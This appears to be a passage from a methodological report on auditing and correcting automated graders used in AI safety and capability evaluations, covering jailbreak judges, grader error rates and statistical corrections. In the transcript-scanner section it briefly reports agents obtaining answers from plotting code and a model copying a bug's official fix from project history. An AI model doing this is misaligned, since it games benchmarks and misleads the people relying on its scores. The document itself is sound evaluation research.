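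False flags may also have affected which requests were chosen. The team first ran candidate requests on 12 systems and kept those for which the evaluator judged at least two responses unsafe. Among these, it preferred requests that most systems had handled safely. If the evaluator falsely flagged 10% of safe responses independently, about a third of requests that never produced an unsafe response would get at least two flags. Two people then picked the final requests, choosing ones with a clearly harmful purpose. This would have removed harmless requests but not harmful ones that every system had refused.

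Maple and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tuned the evaluator to miss few hazardous responses, knowing this would increase false flags. Both error rates are above their target, and they advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They also warn that errors may vary by system, hazard and type of jailbreak, in which case a common reference would not remove them.

### Errors that differ between systems

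In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how large that effect can be. In their example, two systems each give an unsafe response half the time, and a judge grades both with 80% accuracy. The middle two rows below are calculated from their other figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
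| Unsafe responses flagged | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Reported unsafe rate | 46% | 60% |

The systems are equally safe, but B looks 14 points worse. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both. A reader would need both error rates for each system.

There is some evidence that such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models. In another study, measured unsafe rates fell as responses got longer, possibly because the judge's errors depended on length. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak method.

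Some studies sample many responses to each request and count the request as a successful attack if the judge flags any of them. This magnifies the effect of false flags. Suppose a system never gives an unsafe response and a judge falsely flags 1% of its responses at random. With one response per request, the reported success rate is 1%. With 50 it is about 39%, and with 392, the number used in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, it is 98%. The rate rises because the judge has more chances to make a mistake on each request, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

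Some requests in a safety evaluation may not be harmful, much as a reference answer in a knowledge test can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests, for which earlier researchers had reported compliance rates of 31% to 52% without any jailbreak. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered the two harmless requests would look unsafe even if the judge correctly recorded that it had complied.

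### How much compliance graders disagree

Different graders can give very different unsafe rates for the same responses. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models use the same written definitions to sort two sets of 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table shows the share that each model classed as compliance.

| Grader | First set | Second set |
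|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the responses in the second set as compliance, yet it agreed with Gemini, the study's reference grader, on 78.0% of them. Gemini had labelled 71.6% as refusals, so a program that labelled every response a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often. Of the 128 responses that Gemini labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. A developer who relied on the agreement figure could conclude that an unsafe model was safe.

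Even the graders that found the most compliance may have missed some. People labeled a sample from each set, and their labels imply compliance rates of about 27% and 28%, compared with Gemini's 17% and 15% on the same samples. However, the samples were small, and the people used slightly different categories.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, measured errors more directly by testing six published evaluators against human labels. One of the two datasets has 330 responses, none of them outright refusals. People had labeled 73 of these responses as successful attacks. The counts below are calculated from Mu's percentages for three of the evaluators.

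| Evaluator | Successes found | Successes missed | False flags | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 6 | 10 | 77 |
| StrongReject | 65 | 8 | 15 | 80 |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 18 | 30 | 85 |

The JailbreakBench grader missed a quarter of the successful attacks, but it also counted some safe responses as successes, so its total was only 12 too high. Because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out in the total, the individual verdicts are much less accurate than the total suggests. A safer system would produce fewer successes to miss and more safe responses to flag wrongly, so the overestimate would grow.

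JADES was also the most accurate on the other dataset, which included refusals. JADES's developers built that dataset, so it might have favored their method, but JADES also did best on the dataset in the table, which came from the developers of JailMeter, a competing evaluator.

JADES splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each one, which seems to contradict the finding by Dev and colleagues at RAND that splitting a rubric makes grading worse. The results may differ because JADES writes new sub-questions for each request, describing what a harmful answer to that request would contain, whereas the RAND study derived one set of criteria from HarmBench's general rubric and applied it to every response.

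The studies also measured success differently. Mu converted JADES's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, so a score in the middle of the scale could still produce the right verdict, while RAND's measure penalized any distance from the human score. The studies used different language models as graders, and each changed several things besides splitting the rubric. A developer choosing between a whole rubric and a split one would therefore need to test both on responses from its own evaluation.

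## How to audit a grader

An audit measures a grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its marks with those of careful humans on the same answers. The auditors first define what counts as correct and choose a sample of answers. People then mark the sample without seeing the grader's marks, and settle their disagreements. The auditors estimate the error rates for each model and type of answer, fix the reference answers or instructions that caused the errors, and test the grader again on new answers. Feng and colleagues followed most of these steps when they compared FactForm with eight other graders.

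### Defining and marking correct answers

Auditors should first define what counts as correct, because the same grader can look strict or accurate depending on whether the markers follow the reference or the facts. To learn whether a grader follows its instructions, auditors should show the markers the reference. To learn how much a model knows, they should have the markers look up the facts, as Feng and colleagues did. Under that study's guide, an answer was correct if it gave what the question asked for without a material factual error, and incorrect if it contained such an error or left out a required part. Answers that said nothing substantive had a separate label, as did answers that nobody could judge, for example because the question depended on an unstated date.

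A guide also needs rules for partial lists, imprecise dates and answers that add false details, all of which some research teams have accepted and others have rejected. Auditors should finish the guide before they see the grader's mistakes, because otherwise they may be tempted to write rules that excuse those mistakes.

Annotators who know the grader's score may lean toward it. Feng and colleagues therefore stored the scores for all 998 answers before labeling began and did not show them to the annotators. The two annotators labeled the 400 sampled answers independently, in different orders, and recorded a source for each label. They were told not to use language models, which could have repeated the graders' mistakes. By their own account, one spent about 11 hours and the other about seven. These were general-knowledge questions, and an audit of virology answers would probably take much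 longer and need experts.

### Sampling the disputed answers

A random sample of a good grader's verdicts contains few errors. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, and 80% of a model's answers are correct. A random sample of 400 would contain 320 correct answers, with about 16 false rejections, and 80 wrong answers, with one or two false acceptances. If the markers found two false acceptances, the 95% interval for the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts would be 0.3% to 9%. The markers would spend most of their time on answers that the grader had obviously marked correctly.

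Running several graders first helps show which answers to check, because when two graders give an answer opposite marks, one of them must be wrong. Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with three ordinary language-model graders. They classed an answer as disputed if FactForm's score and another grader's differed by at least 0.25 or fell on opposite sides of 0.5, or if either grader gave no score. This picked out 167 of the 998 answers. They had people mark all 167, along with 233 chosen at random from the other 831. A random sample of 400 from the full set would have included only about 67 of the disputed answers.

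The undisputed answers still need checking, because all the graders can make the same mistake. But the combined sample has far too many hard cases, so the auditors have to reweight it. Each disputed answer represents only itself and has a weight of 1. Each of the 233 represents 831/233, or about 3.6 answers. If *w* is an answer's weight, *c* is 1 when the humans marked it correct and 0 otherwise, and *g* is 1 when the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, then

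$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}$$

Specificity uses the same calculation on the wrong answers. The table shows invented results for a sample with this design.

| Group | Answers marked | Weight | Correct | Correct but rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 167 | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Other | 233 | 3.57 | 170 | 4 |

The grader rejected 64 of 270 correct answers without weights (sensitivity 0.76) and about 74 of 706 with them (sensitivity 0.89). The effect was similar in the real audit, where FactForm's balanced error, the average of its strict and lenient errors, was 0.146 without weights and 0.077 with them.

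A drawback of weighting is that one more mistake among the 233 answers would count as 3.6 mistakes. The sample is also most informative about the language-model graders, because Feng and colleagues did not deliberately add answers on which FactForm disagreed with exact match or the trained equivalence models.

### How many answers to check

The sample size depends on what the auditors want to know. The simplest aim is to show that a flaw is uncommon. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates how many cases people must check and find unflawed to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are flawed.

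Suppose that 5% of cases are flawed and reviewers catch 80% of flaws. The chance that they find a flaw in any one case is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance that they find none in *n* cases is 0.96ⁿ. This drops below 0.05 when *n* reaches 74, which Mohl and colleagues round to 75. The table gives the number of clean cases needed for other values.

| Share of flaws that reviewers catch | To rule out a 5% rate | To rule out a 3% rate | To rule out a 1% rate |
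|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 80% | 74 | 124 | 373 |
| 50% | 119 | 199 | 598 |

Mohl and colleagues give the figures 99 and 199 for a rate of 2.5%, but under the formula they fit 3%. The calculation assumes that cases are independent and that reviewers confirm every suspected flaw before counting it. Many errors may remain even after a clean result, since an error rate just under 5% would mean over 200 wrong marks on a benchmark the size of SimpleQA.

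Estimating a grader's sensitivity takes more work because only the correct answers in the sample count toward it. With 100 correct answers and a true sensitivity of 0.85, the 95% interval extends about seven percentage points either way. The precision of a specificity estimate depends in the same way on the number of wrong answers, which are scarce when the model is strong. A model that is right 95% of the time gives 100 wrong answers in every 2,000. Auditors could add wrong answers from a weaker model, but this works only if the grader rejects both models' wrong answers at the same rate.

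### When human markers disagree

A third person settled the 44 disagreements between Feng and colleagues' two annotators, with access to both sets of marks and reasons but not the graders' scores. They sided with the first annotator on 26 answers and the second on 15, and chose a different label for the other three. The disagreements were partly due to the first annotator being stricter, marking 113 answers incorrect compared with the second's 88.

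The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.74 overall. Like Scott's π, κ corrects for chance agreement, but it uses each annotator's own share of each label. Agreement was 0.85 on the randomly chosen answers and only 0.50 on the disputed ones, so the annotators disagreed more on the answers that divided the graders, which are the ones this kind of sampling collects.

The choice of whose marks to follow changed the measured errors considerably. The table shows the balanced error of FactForm and of the plain correct-or-incorrect grader under four ways of handling the 44 answers.

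| Treatment of the 44 disagreements | FactForm | Correct-or-incorrect grader |
|---|---|---|
| Third person decides | 0.077 | 0.112 |
| Follow the first annotator | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| Follow the second annotator | 0.085 | 0.128 |
| Drop the answers | 0.061 | 0.101 |

FactForm had the lower error every time, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure. Dropping the disagreements made both graders look better because it removed hard cases. An audit that reports only answers on which everyone agreed will understate the grader's error.

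Human marking mistakes also distort a grader's measured J. Mistakes unrelated to the grader's own lower it, just as independent label errors lower a hallucination detector's measured AUROC. If people are right about 95% of the answers they mark correct and 95% of those they mark wrong, a perfect grader would have a measured J of 0.90. If people and the grader tend to make the same mistakes, the measured J can be too high. Adding more markers would reduce careless errors, but wouldn't settle which answer is correct when a question has two reasonable readings.

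### Finding the causes and testing again

An overall error rate can hide large differences between types of question or answer. FactForm's balanced error was 0.111 on Natural Questions and 0.044 on TriviaQA. On answers that the original dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect, its balanced error was 0.156, about half that of the ordinary language-model graders. On answers marked correct, FactForm's balanced error was 0.244, worse than the plain correct-or-incorrect grader's 0.192.

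Measuring a grader's error rate on each system takes a larger sample. The 998 answers came from five systems, so the 400 human marks average 80 per system. That is enough to notice a grader that fails badly on one system, but not to measure a difference of a few percentage points.

The auditors then have to find out why each error occurred. In their earlier pilot, Feng and colleagues checked the references for 60 answers to 52 questions. Four questions were ambiguous, 11 reference lists were partly wrong, and three lists could not be settled either way. For a question about where a river begins and ends, the reference gave only the end. Clearer grading instructions can't fix a reference like that. Of the correct answers that exact match rejected, ten meant the same as a reference, so the grader was at fault in those cases.

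Auditors should look for faulty reference answers in a random sample of questions as well as among one model's failures, or the repairs will favor that model, as they did on PHYBench. After any repair, they should regrade every model's answers with the new version.

The repaired grader also needs a test on new questions, since its developers may have fitted it to the old mistakes. Feng and colleagues developed FactForm on 624 answers and then stopped changing it. For the final test, they excluded every question they had used before and any that shared at least 80% of its words with one of those. They also set the criteria for success in advance. FactForm met them all, but it only narrowly met the one for how much its scores varied between runs. The limit was 0.005 more variation than the correct-or-incorrect grader, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference was 0.0050.

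Some checks need no human marks. Before labeling began, the team measured how often FactForm accepted an answer that the correct-or-incorrect grader rejected. The rate was 8.5% on the new answers and 9.7% on the development answers. A large change in this rate would suggest that the answers or the grader had changed and that the old error rates might no longer apply.

### Borrowing from record linkage

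Record linkage projects also have to check automatic matchers' decisions, and some use the same kind of sample. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked voters in the 1932 and 1936 registers of Alameda County, California, to study how many had changed party. They compared their program with an existing one, fastLink. A labeler checked 800 links without knowing which program had made them. The sample had 200 links made by both programs and 300 made by each program alone.

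The records held too little information to decide whether 49 of the links were true. McVeigh and colleagues first excluded these links, then counted them all as false. The table adds a result, calculated from their counts, that treats all 49 as true.

| Undecidable links | False links, all voters | False links, voters who had moved |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as true | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Excluded | 10.8% | 6.2% |
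| Counted as false | 14.3% | 17.3% |

These figures are for the team's own program. Excluding the undecidable links hides how uncertain the rate is for people who moved. Their true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, even before allowing for chance. A grader audit can calculate a similar range by counting the answers that nobody can judge as all correct, then as all wrong. If the two counts lead to different conclusions, the audit hasn't settled the question.

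An audit that checks only the answers a grader accepted can't find false rejections. Similarly, the voter audit covered only the links that a program had made, so it could not count missed links.

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, estimated the share of false links for every possible cutoff weight, so that users could choose one. Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes*, explain that the method fits one bell-shaped curve to the weights of the matches and another to those of the non-matches, after a transformation. Let π be the share of pairs that match, and let M(c) and N(c) be the shares of matches and non-matches with weights above a cutoff *c*. Then

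$$\text{false-match rate} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,N(c)}{\pi\,M(c) + (1-\pi)\,N(c)}$$

For a grader that gives scores, M(c) is its sensitivity at cutoff c, and N(c) is one minus its specificity at that cutoff. The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on both, and on the share of the model's answers that are correct.

Unlike the usual Fellegi-Sunter error estimates, Belin and Rubin's method does not assume that the fields in a record are independent. But Haque and Mengersen note that it needs good labeled examples and can fail if the distribution of either group's weights has several peaks. It would probably work poorly for language-model graders, because many of them give only a few distinct scores.

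Estimating error rates without labeled examples is even harder. Winkler's *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* offers a method for cases where true matches are well separated from other pairs, but considers the general problem "likely impossible". *A case study in record linkage* warns that existing methods can give conflicting estimates of the same errors.

A newer approach adds artificial records that have no true match, so any link to one must be false. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, make these records resemble those in the larger of two files and add one for every ten real records. Suppose a file has 10,000 real records and 1,000 artificial ones, and the program makes 2,000 links to the real records and 30 to the artificial ones. The real records are ten times as numerous, so about 300 of the 2,000 links to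 them, or 15%, are probably false.

In tests with known matches, these estimates were off by about 15% of the true rate on average, while estimates based on the linkage programs' own probabilities were off by 20% to 200%. On an Italian household survey, about 70% of fastLink's links were false. Its own probabilities implied 13%, while the artificial records gave an estimate of about 64%. Estimates from artificial records can also be far off. For one program run on data from northern Italy, they gave a rate of about 17% when the true rate was 7%.

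Auditors could similarly give a grader answers known to be wrong and count how many it accepts. This would estimate specificity without anyone marking new answers. The planted answers would have to resemble the mistakes that models make, because a random name can be too easy to reject. The test wouldn't measure false rejections. It also wouldn't give the number of false acceptances in a real set of answers, since nobody knows how many of those answers are wrong.

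### Inferring error rates from agreement

A latent class model can estimate graders' error rates without human marks or planted answers. It treats each answer's correctness as a hidden category and finds the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among several graders' marks on the same answers. McVeigh and colleagues explain that the Fellegi-Sunter model with independent fields is a latent class model, with fields in place of graders.

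Three graders are enough for the calculation, just as three fields are in record linkage. The unknowns are each grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the share θ of answers that are correct. As with fields, the model assumes that the graders' mistakes are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones. The covariance between the marks of graders 1 and 2, which measures how much more often they accept the same answers than chance would predict, is then

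$$\theta(1-\theta)\,J_1 J_2$$

Accurate graders agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do. If graders 1 and 2 have a high covariance with each other but a low covariance with grader 3, grader 3 is probably the inaccurate one.

The method fails when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, but the reference list omits 120 of them. Three graders use this list, and each accepts 95% of the listed correct answers and 5% of all other answers, including the 120. On average, each grader accepts 456 of the 480 listed answers and six of the 120 omitted ones, so its true sensitivity is 0.77.

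| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 60% | 48% |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The model's two categories fit the data perfectly, but they separate answers that are on the list from answers that are not. The model classifies the 120 answers missing from the list as wrong and treats the graders' rejections of them as correct. Collecting more answers would not reveal the problem, and neither would adding another grader that used the same list.

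The fields of a record often depend on each other, as forenames and surnames do. Graders' marks probably depend on each other even more if the graders use the same references or were trained on similar text. A grader that looks up facts would make some different mistakes, but only human marks can show whether the hidden category is correctness. Latent class estimates are therefore better for choosing which answers people should check than for replacing those checks.

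### Scanning transcripts for faulty tasks

Some false rejections come from tasks that don't tell the model how to write its answer. In July 2026, Mohl and colleagues tested whether language models could find this and other task faults by reading transcripts, the records of everything an AI agent did during a task. Their scanners were prompts for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each scanner had the model rate one of four faults from 0 to 3: an unclear answer format, access to the answer, a task that is easy to guess, or broken tools. A rating of at least 2 counted as a flag.

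The table shows how the scanners for unclear answer formats compared with human reviewers.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Flag from either model | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Average rating, rounded down | 0.15 | 0.98 |

Reviewers checked 163 of the 895 transcripts and confirmed an unclear format in 20, of which GPT-5.4 had flagged 14. After weighting for how the transcripts were sampled, its estimated sensitivity is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.51. The unweighted figure is higher, at 0.70, because the team deliberately checked a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others. The six that GPT-5.4 missed came from groups with few checks, so they represented about three times as many transcripts as the 14 it flagged.

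The scanners still found real faults. Some questions in CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research, did not specify the number of significant digits. Another question was about the color of a line, and its grading accepted "blue" but not "light blue" or a matching color code. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, some reasonable fixes failed because hidden tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular directory name.

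Other faults can raise scores even if the grader works perfectly. CORE-Bench agents could read some answers in the plotting code without running the analysis, and sometimes guessed that a p-value was "<0.05". On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a bug's official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the programmers' comments. An audit that looked only for false rejections would miss these faults and make the benchmark seem too hard.

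Many flags were wrong because the scanners didn't account for how the benchmark worked. In CVE-Bench, agents try to break into web applications, and the scanners flagged nearly all of its transcripts for access to hidden information. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 treated ordinary messages in the conversation as leaked answers. People therefore need to check each flag.

The human labels may also be unreliable, because reviewers of the final test transcripts could see the scanners' output and may have agreed with it too readily. For unclear formats, GPT-5.4's agreement with reviewers on the four-point scale was 0.74 in this test, but 0.19 on earlier transcripts that people had rated without seeing the output. The two sets covered different benchmarks and were sampled differently, so the rise may have other causes. GPT-5.4's agreement on access to answers was slightly lower in the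 final test than on the earlier transcripts. Mohl and colleagues also report that reviewers often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a fault.

A scanner like this can help find faults but can't easily show that a benchmark has few of them. With a sensitivity of 0.25, it would have to check 239 transcripts and find no real faults to rule out a 5% fault rate. At a specificity of 0.97, it would also raise about seven false alarms for people to check.

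### What developers should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can get full, half or no credit for each. The table summarizes the criteria on grading open answers.

| Subject | Minimum for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
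|---|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | How the developers made it, and who wrote it | Any quality checks, and how they handled ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Their qualifications, their instructions, whether they marked blind, and whether they largely agreed | Their number and recruitment, how many marked each answer, how they settled disagreements, and an agreement statistic |
| Language-model grader | The underlying model and a description of its instructions | Any changes to the model, an example prompt, and how the developers combined repeated marks |
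| Check of the language-model grader | Whether the developers compared it with experts, another automated grader or nothing | An agreement statistic, and whether the comparison covered all the answers or only some |

Some of this information, such as a detailed rubric for making a pathogen, could be dangerous. Developers can leave it out without losing credit if they show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for it in the report.

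STREAM assesses reporting, not test quality, so full credit doesn't mean a grader is accurate. A developer that never checked its grader can get full credit for that criterion by briefly explaining why. Comparing the grader with another language model also counts as a check, even though both may make the same mistakes.

An agreement statistic can fail to show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting, three experts mark a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. But a grader that gave every response two points fewer than the experts did would have a rank correlation of 1, and would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. For pass-or-fail marks, developers should publish the four counts behind sensitivity and specificity for each model, along with any sampling weights.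 For scores on a scale, they should report the average difference from the experts and its direction. Readers could then tell which way the grader erred and adjust the published score.

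## How to correct a score for grader error

Once an audit has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity, developers can solve the formula for the expected score backwards to estimate the model's true accuracy. If the grader accepted a share *p* of the answers, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

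Feng and colleagues' plain correct-or-incorrect grader had a sensitivity of 0.802 and a specificity of 0.973, so J is 0.775. If it gives a model a score of 0.492, the corrected score is (0.492 − 0.027)/0.775, or 0.60. Subtracting 0.027 removes the score that a model would get with no correct answers, and dividing by J rescales the result so that a model with all correct answers would score 1.

A small change in the sensitivity changes the answer noticeably:

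| Sensitivity used | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.643 |
| 0.78 | 0.618 |
| 0.802 | 0.600 |
| 0.82 | 0.586 |
| 0.85 | 0.565 |

A random sample with 272 correct answers, the number in Feng and colleagues' audit, would leave the sensitivity uncertain by about 0.05 either way, roughly the range of the table. Specificity matters less here, since changing it from 0.973 to 0.95 lowers the corrected score only to 0.588.

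### Putting the grader's uncertainty into the interval

A corrected score has three sources of random error: the questions in the benchmark, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the grader marks *n* answers, and a separate audit covers m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers. With *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

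Dividing by J multiplies every error in the numerator by 1/J, so it multiplies the variance by 1/J². That factor is 1.7 when J is 0.775, 11 when J is 0.3 and 100 when J is 0.1.

Suppose Feng and colleagues' grader marks 4,000 answers, and people audit another 400, of which 240 are correct. The 95% interval around 0.60 is then 0.55 to 0.65. Treating the error rates as exactly known would give 0.58 to 0.62, which is far too narrow. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of sensitivity. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that having the grader mark more answers can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the audit. Even with unlimited graded answers, the margin would shrink only from 4.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

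The weights in the formula determine which audited answers most affect the precision of the corrected score. For a strong model, θ is near 1, so the precision depends mostly on the correct answers in the audit. When the score measures something rare, such as unsafe responses from a well-behaved model, θ is near 0 and the precision depends mostly on the negative cases, which here are the safe responses.

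*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the second case. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test's estimated specificity was 31/32, because one of 32 people without HIV had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%. If a second person among the 32 had tested positive, it would have been below zero.

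Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often gives negative values. This also happens with graders. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates at which models recommended items that were not in a catalog. For films, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

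An impossible value can also mean that the error rates don't apply to the answers being scored. Feng and colleagues' grader should accept at most 80.2% of any model's answers on average, so a score of 85% would give a corrected accuracy of 106%. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured error rates on a full test set and used them to correct scores that mostly came from easier parts of it. Of the 35 corrected scores, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had 95% intervals entirely above 100%. Capping such values at 100% would hide the evidence that the error rates may not apply.

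Small audits also need an adjusted confidence interval. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it assumes the errors follow a bell curve. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, published in November 2025, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the grader's two records, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. This avoids treating a grader as perfect because it made no mistakes in the audit.

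*MemoReason* (2026) used a grader of this kind, which agreed with a human annotator on all 200 audited answers. The paper gives 98.2% as the lower 95% bound for both sensitivity and specificity. That bound fits the overall agreement, but sensitivity is measured only on the correct answers and specificity only on the incorrect ones. If half of the 200 were correct, the bound for each would be 96.4%.

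### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human marks. People audit a random sample of the model's answers and find a share Ȳ correct. The grader marks the same sample and all the other answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the accuracy as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + (p_{\text{others}} - p_{\text{audit}})$$

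where the last two terms are the shares that the grader accepted among the other answers and in the audit. Survey statisticians know this as the difference estimator.

Suppose people audit 200 answers and find 124 correct (0.62). The grader accepts 104 of the same 200 (0.52) and accepts the unaudited answers at a rate of 0.492. The corrected estimate is 0.62 + (0.492 − 0.52) = 0.592. The grader is too strict, but its average bias should be the same in both groups, so subtracting one acceptance rate from the other cancels it. The remaining difference suggests that the audited answers were slightly easier than the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate.

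*PPI++* (2023) multiplies the adjustment by λ, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With λ = 0.7, the corrected score in the example is 0.600. The best λ approaches 0 as J does, so a poor grader has little influence on the result, whereas it makes a Rogan-Gladen estimate very uncertain.

Prediction-powered inference also works directly with partial credit and rubric scores, because it needs only averages. Rogan-Gladen needs separate categories, but it can handle more than two. For SimpleQA's three marks, auditors would estimate how often each true category gets each mark, then solve the equations. Suppose a grader marks 40% of answers correct, 30% incorrect and 30% not attempted, and its only error is marking a quarter of incorrect answers as not attempted. The true share of incorrect answers is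 then 30%/0.75, or 40%, and the true share not attempted is 20%. Each extra category adds error rates to estimate, so the audit has to be larger.

### Precision, assumptions and labeling costs

The table compares the methods when people audit 400 answers from the model under test, the grader marks another 4,000, and the true accuracy is 0.60. The stronger grader is the one from Feng and colleagues' test, and the weaker one has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65. The margins are calculated from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

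| Method | 95% margin, J = 0.775 | 95% margin, J = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |

With the weaker grader, two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the grader and using the human marks alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, but neither is guaranteed to be more precise than human marks alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the analysis in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that Rogan-Gladen can be more precise than human marks only when J is above about 0.71. For the original prediction-powered method, a variance comparison in *Demystifying Prediction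 Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) implies a threshold of about 0.5 when the audit is small and the raw score is close to the true accuracy.

In theory, PPI++ is essentially never worse than human labels alone, but it may not be better in practice. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using graders with J between 0.14 and 0.46 and about 41 to 49 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The ordinary formula gives a width of about 23 to 26 points for the human labels alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of language-model judges for occupational tasks, found that intervals using the judges' ratings were 1% to 12% wider than those from human labels alone.

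The advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that one audit might be enough to correct many models' scores. It assumes only that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the audited answers and the scored ones, so the proportion of correct answers can differ between the two sets. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average bias is the same on both sets, but this bias changes with the model's accuracy. For example, Feng and colleagues' grader would understate a true accuracy of 0.90 by 0.175. It would score a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 at 0.492, and adding 0.175 to that score would give 0.667. Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 0.60, provided the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers.

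Comparing ten models with prediction-powered inference, at 400 audited answers per model, requires 4,000 human marks. The Rogan-Gladen correction could use 400 in total if the grader's error rates are the same for every model.

With either method, auditors who included extra disputed answers have to apply the sampling weights. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same data to build a predictor and to correct it, because the predictor's errors will look smaller than they are. For a grader, the data used to build it includes any answers used to tune its instructions.

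### Tests of the Rogan-Gladen correction

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested its version of the correction in 10,000 simulations per setting, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 graded answers and 200 audited ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few accuracies where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers roughly cancel.

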